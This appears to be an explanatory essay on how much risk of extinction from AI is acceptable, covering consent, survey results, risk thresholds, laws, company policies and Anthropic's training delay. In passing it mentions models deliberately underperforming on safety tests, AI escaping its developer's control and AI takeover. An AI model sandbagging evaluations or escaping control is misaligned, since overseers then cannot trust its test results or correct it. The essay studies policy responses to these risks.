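Neither version of contractualism handles extinction well. Suppose one AI is certain to kill 800 million people, whom nobody can identify in advance, and another has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion. Before the event, each person faces a 10% risk from either AI and so has the same objection to both. If we judge afterwards, the first AI is harder to defend, because it is certain to leave victims with a very strong objection, while the second will probably leave none. Anyone who thinks extinction is especially bad will think the second should be harder to defend. Contractualism also struggles to count the loss of future generations, because people who never exist can't object.

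### The case for consent

In medicine, a doctor must explain the risks of an operation and the patient may refuse. Häggström argues that it seems immoral at first sight for Sam Altman to risk other people's lives without similar consent. He thinks the closest comparison in earlier writing is geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate on a large scale), which would also affect almost everyone.

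If everyone must consent, everyone has a veto. Even if only one person in a million refused, 8,000 people worldwide could each stop the project. Hardly any of the large technologies that made the world richer could have gone ahead under such a rule. But Hansson says that people without a veto have lost the right to opt out, so it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

Häggström accepts that the medical rule doesn't suit decisions on this scale, but still thinks the companies need collective consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He adds that this would be necessary even if AI were certain not to kill anyone, because the companies' plans would transform work and the rest of society. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests asking for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

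A majority vote avoids giving one person a veto, but the majority would still be accepting the risk for everyone who voted against it, and for children who can't vote. National elections can't provide everyone's consent either. AI was an issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and an expert quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) said voters had shown they were unhappy about it. But Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

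Someone with a fatal disease might object that nobody asked for their consent to delay a cure. The usual reply is that failing to provide a new cure doesn't violate people's rights in the way that endangering their lives does. This distinction is reasonable but less persuasive if a government uses force to stop other people from developing the cure.

Voters would also need to know how much risk they were accepting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept and still let AI development continue. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases.

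### What people say they would accept

A survey of 933 Australians asked about several such trade-offs. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these results:

- 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- More than half would support a delay of 50 years.
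- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The first result shows little about what people would give up for safety, because anyone can say that a product should be very safe without giving anything up. The questions about delay are more useful because they include a specific sacrifice. If the sample was representative, the sampling error in these percentages would be only about three points. But the questions were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when the choice is real.

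The respondents' answers don't fit a calculation that counts only years of life. At present death rates, about 8% of today's population would die during a ten-year delay. If superintelligence could have saved most of them, as Bostrom assumes, a delay that lowers the risk by only 4.5 percentage points would leave people alive now worse off on average. If only life expectancy mattered, 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 33%. The respondents may give humanity's survival more weight than it has in Bostrom's models, or they may doubt that AI would save those lives.

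Noetel also says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times that of flying. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, so that would mean roughly 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI. That number is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it, which put the risk of catastrophe between 2% and 12% by 2100. The survey is evidence that many Australians want less risk than AI experts predict, but it is weaker evidence of the exact gap. It also doesn't settle the disagreement among respondents, half of whom refused a 1% risk.

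### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A government could turn a decision about acceptable risk into a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which specify the abilities that would lead a company to add safety measures to a model or hold it back. Lawmakers also use compute thresholds, which are based on how much computation was used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues recommend these only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination.

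Companies prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before releasing it. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people would misuse the model, how well its safeguards would work and how society would respond. Risk thresholds could also tempt a company to produce an artificially low estimate.

Risk thresholds have advantages too. They tie a company's decisions to the harm society cares about, and they make it harder for the company to put off deciding what risk is acceptable until it has seen how large the risk is. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold.

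Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance of an attack is then about 2 in 10,000 a year. If a regulator allows AI to add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, the capability threshold is the level of help that makes these people one and a half times as likely to succeed. A model that made them three times as likely to succeed would add 4 in 10,000, so the company could release it only with safeguards that blocked at least three-quarters of the extra risk.

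Nobody knows the first two numbers in this example very accurately. But a company can't avoid the problem by using only a capability threshold, because it still has to decide how much help is too much. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability tests can contain a hidden judgement about how much risk to tolerate.

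Capability thresholds also work only if the tests are trustworthy. Häggström notes that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model might also deliberately perform badly, so testers would have to know it was honest before they could trust a test meant to show it was safe.

Several groups are trying to make risk estimates good enough to use directly. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe how to adapt fault trees and similar methods to AI, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, do the same for probabilistic risk assessment. Developers have few suitable standards to follow. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most AI risk standards were written for narrow-purpose systems, before today's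 general models existed.

### Proposals for intolerable risks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. The companies could define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

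In recommendations published that month, Raman and colleagues advise developers to leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates and to compare the risk with what people could already do without the model. They want governments, companies and outside groups to set the thresholds together, and would accept "good, not perfect" ones for now.

Raman and colleagues define intolerable risk broadly, including mass discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and the loss of human control. This definition usefully covers harms that are already happening, but it also groups together outcomes of very different severity, and they don't give definitive limits on how likely each outcome is allowed to be.

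*Affirmative safety* gives illustrative limits. It uses the same limit, 1 in 100,000, for AI escaping human control, which could lead to extinction, and for a major national security risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks. It allows 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A regulator who thought extinction was much worse than a cyberattack would want different limits for the two. A 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction would mean 80,000 expected deaths.

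### The arms-race objection

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies, and many organisations that work on AI safety, have replaced ordinary safety goals with the logic of an arms race. The companies say America must build and adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China, then decide for themselves how much risk this justifies. Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that AI researchers have taken terms such as "safety case" from engineering and given them weaker meanings.

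They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and proposed his limits for nuclear power during a real arms race. Starr still thought that letting technical experts make the final decision was a sign of an autocratic society.

Their objection to companies choosing everyone's risk is strong, and accepting it doesn't require any particular view of the chance of extinction. They are less convincing when they treat concern about extinction as an excuse for weaker standards. Some people do use it that way, since fear of a rival's dangerous AI can be a reason to race. But Stuart Russell uses the same concern to demand limits far stricter than those for reactors.

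Nuclear regulators also have a weaker record than this argument suggests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its numerical safety goals in 1986, almost 30 years after the first American commercial plant opened. A similar delay would be more dangerous for AI if the first serious accident could cause human extinction.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Act requires risk measures that account for both severity and probability, but sets no maximum probability.

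The EU's code of practice for these models, published in final form in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the loss of human control. For each, they set risk levels based at least partly on a model's capabilities and explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin and may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. This is closer to reactor licensing than most AI rules are, but each company proposes its own standard, and the code gives no figure for acceptable risk.

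SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify such risks, and the state can fine them for breaking their own published rules.

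Britain's Health and Safety Executive set a maximum frequency for incidents that reach its own benchmark of 50 deaths, but California's law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from deploying a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that made it much more like California's law. Even the original ban would have left courts to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

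Congress has passed no comparable law. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may improve how companies manage risk, but any signatory can withdraw.

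### What the companies promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set safety measures for each level of model capability. The company promised to pause training if its models became too capable for those measures. In February 2026 it removed this unilateral commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could become less safe.

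This is the race argument again, and it can be right about the effect of one company stopping. But the new policy makes the limit on Anthropic's risk depend partly on what its competitors are doing. The old promise could require Anthropic to stop because of the danger of its own models alone, whereas now a reckless rival can make a larger risk acceptable. A British reactor operator could not defend a risk above the "unacceptable" level by pointing to a more dangerous plant elsewhere.

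OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception. In the April 2025 version, the company said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to say so publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but doesn't specify what probability is low enough.

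### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

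The AI Futures Project expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. It and Amodei can both be right, because one is measuring overall AI progress and the other Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor, a six-week delay would halve its lead. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so overall AI progress is delayed by much less than six weeks.

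Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of this wait and of a longer one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping each company's capabilities research at 15% of its computing power.

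| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after each new model | superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | rapid self-improvement of AI | about a year |

The waits have more effect than the single training delay because they apply to every new model. Their effect is still small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they could share the same mistakes.

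Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Of the measures in the table, only the cap on computing power would gain even a year, and Larsen and Dean think even that would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström, who wants the driver to stop, first thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

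Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought the delay was only part of what Anthropic was doing, because the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This is a fair point, since Anthropic was giving up more than the delay alone shows, but we can't infer from it how small the risk must be before training starts again.

### An acceptable chance of extinction

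None of these laws or company policies states an acceptable probability of extinction. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say how small a risk would count as safe or what evidence would lead the company to stop. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also calls for governments to test advanced models as they test airplanes, and to block or reverse the release of any that fall short of high safety standards. Aviation regulators can do this partly because they have specified what failure probability they will allow.

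A company has good reasons not to publish a numerical limit on the risk it will accept. Its risk estimates are unreliable, and even a limit of 1 in a million would invite headlines saying it was willing to kill 8,000 people. CERN had a similar reason for telling officials to describe the chance of disaster as zero. But the lack of a limit also means that Evan Hubinger can put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% without implying that his employer has exceeded a limit it had set.

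Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set such limits. Stuart Russell has asked governments to set a separate limit for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. A limit on extinction risk would have to cover all developers together. If a government allowed a total risk of 1 in a million a year and divided it equally among ten companies, each company's limit would be about 1 in 10 million. The government would still have no authority over companies in other countries.
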